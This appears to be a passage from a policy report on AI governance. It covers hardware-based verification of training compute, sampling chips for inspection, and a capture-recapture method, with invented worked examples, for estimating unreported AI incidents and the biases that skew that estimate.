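Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a hidden training run used 5 per cent of a company's chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). The scheme would reveal a large unreported run and support an honest count of training compute, but it would not show whether the model was dangerous or what its agents did after training.

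| Method | What it could prove | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Available for some chips; Congress may soon require chipmakers to track location |
| Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own settings | Which approved software and settings the chip started with | Built into recent data-centre chips, mainly to protect customers' data |
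| Saved fingerprints of model weights | Whether a declared training run matches the work the chips did | Research proposal |
| Built-in limits on how chips connect or what they run | That the chips could not take part in certain large training runs | Designs and early prototypes |

The last two methods face serious obstacles. The owner has physical control of the chip and may have years to tamper with it, so the chip's security must withstand a well-funded attacker. Repeating part of a training run does not always give exactly the same numbers, which makes it harder to distinguish a false record from ordinary variation. Developers would also need a way to let inspectors process their training data but not copy it.

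Even with a working design, hardware that can verify a whole training run is unlikely to cover most computing power before the 2030s, because a new generation of chips takes years to develop and older hardware would stay in use. Location checks and attestation could help much sooner, but a regulator that needs to verify compute reports in 2027 will have to rely mainly on logs, invoices and electricity meters.

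### Estimating what nobody reported

All these methods find individual omissions. Officials can also estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody has found, by comparing two separate lists of incidents. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company files reports of 12 incidents in a year and outside researchers independently find 10, of which four are also on the company's list. The researchers have found four of the company's 12, or a third. If they were equally likely to find any incident, their 10 are also about a third of the total:

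estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The two lists together contain 18 different incidents (12 + 10 − 4), so the company and the researchers both missed an estimated 12 others.

The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few matches. One more match would lower the estimated total to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40. A standard correction for small samples gives about 28, with a standard error of about seven. The data are therefore consistent with any total from 18, the number of known incidents, to about 41.

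The estimate is also likely to be too low, because some incidents are easier for both sides to find. A break-in at a well-known company will probably appear on both lists, while a few odd requests to an obscure server may appear on neither. In the next invented example, ten of the 50 incidents are prominent, and each side finds 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Prominent | Obscure | All |
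|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Found by the company | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Found by outsiders | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Expected on both lists | 6.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The formula gives 12 × 12 / 6.8, or about 21, less than half the true total. Almost all the matches are prominent incidents, so both sides appear to have found most of what happened. Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answer on average, but with only 0.4 matches expected among the obscure incidents, there would usually be none and the formula would divide by zero.

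Other errors push the estimate up. If the company searches only its test logs and outsiders search only public websites, they will find few of the same incidents even if each search is thorough. The estimate also rises if officials fail to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same event.

The company's list must also be independent of the outsiders' list. If a company adds incidents after reading about them in the press, the number of matches rises and the estimated total falls. The European Commission could try the method on the answers it requested in November, provided OpenAI and Anthropic also say when and how they discovered each incident.
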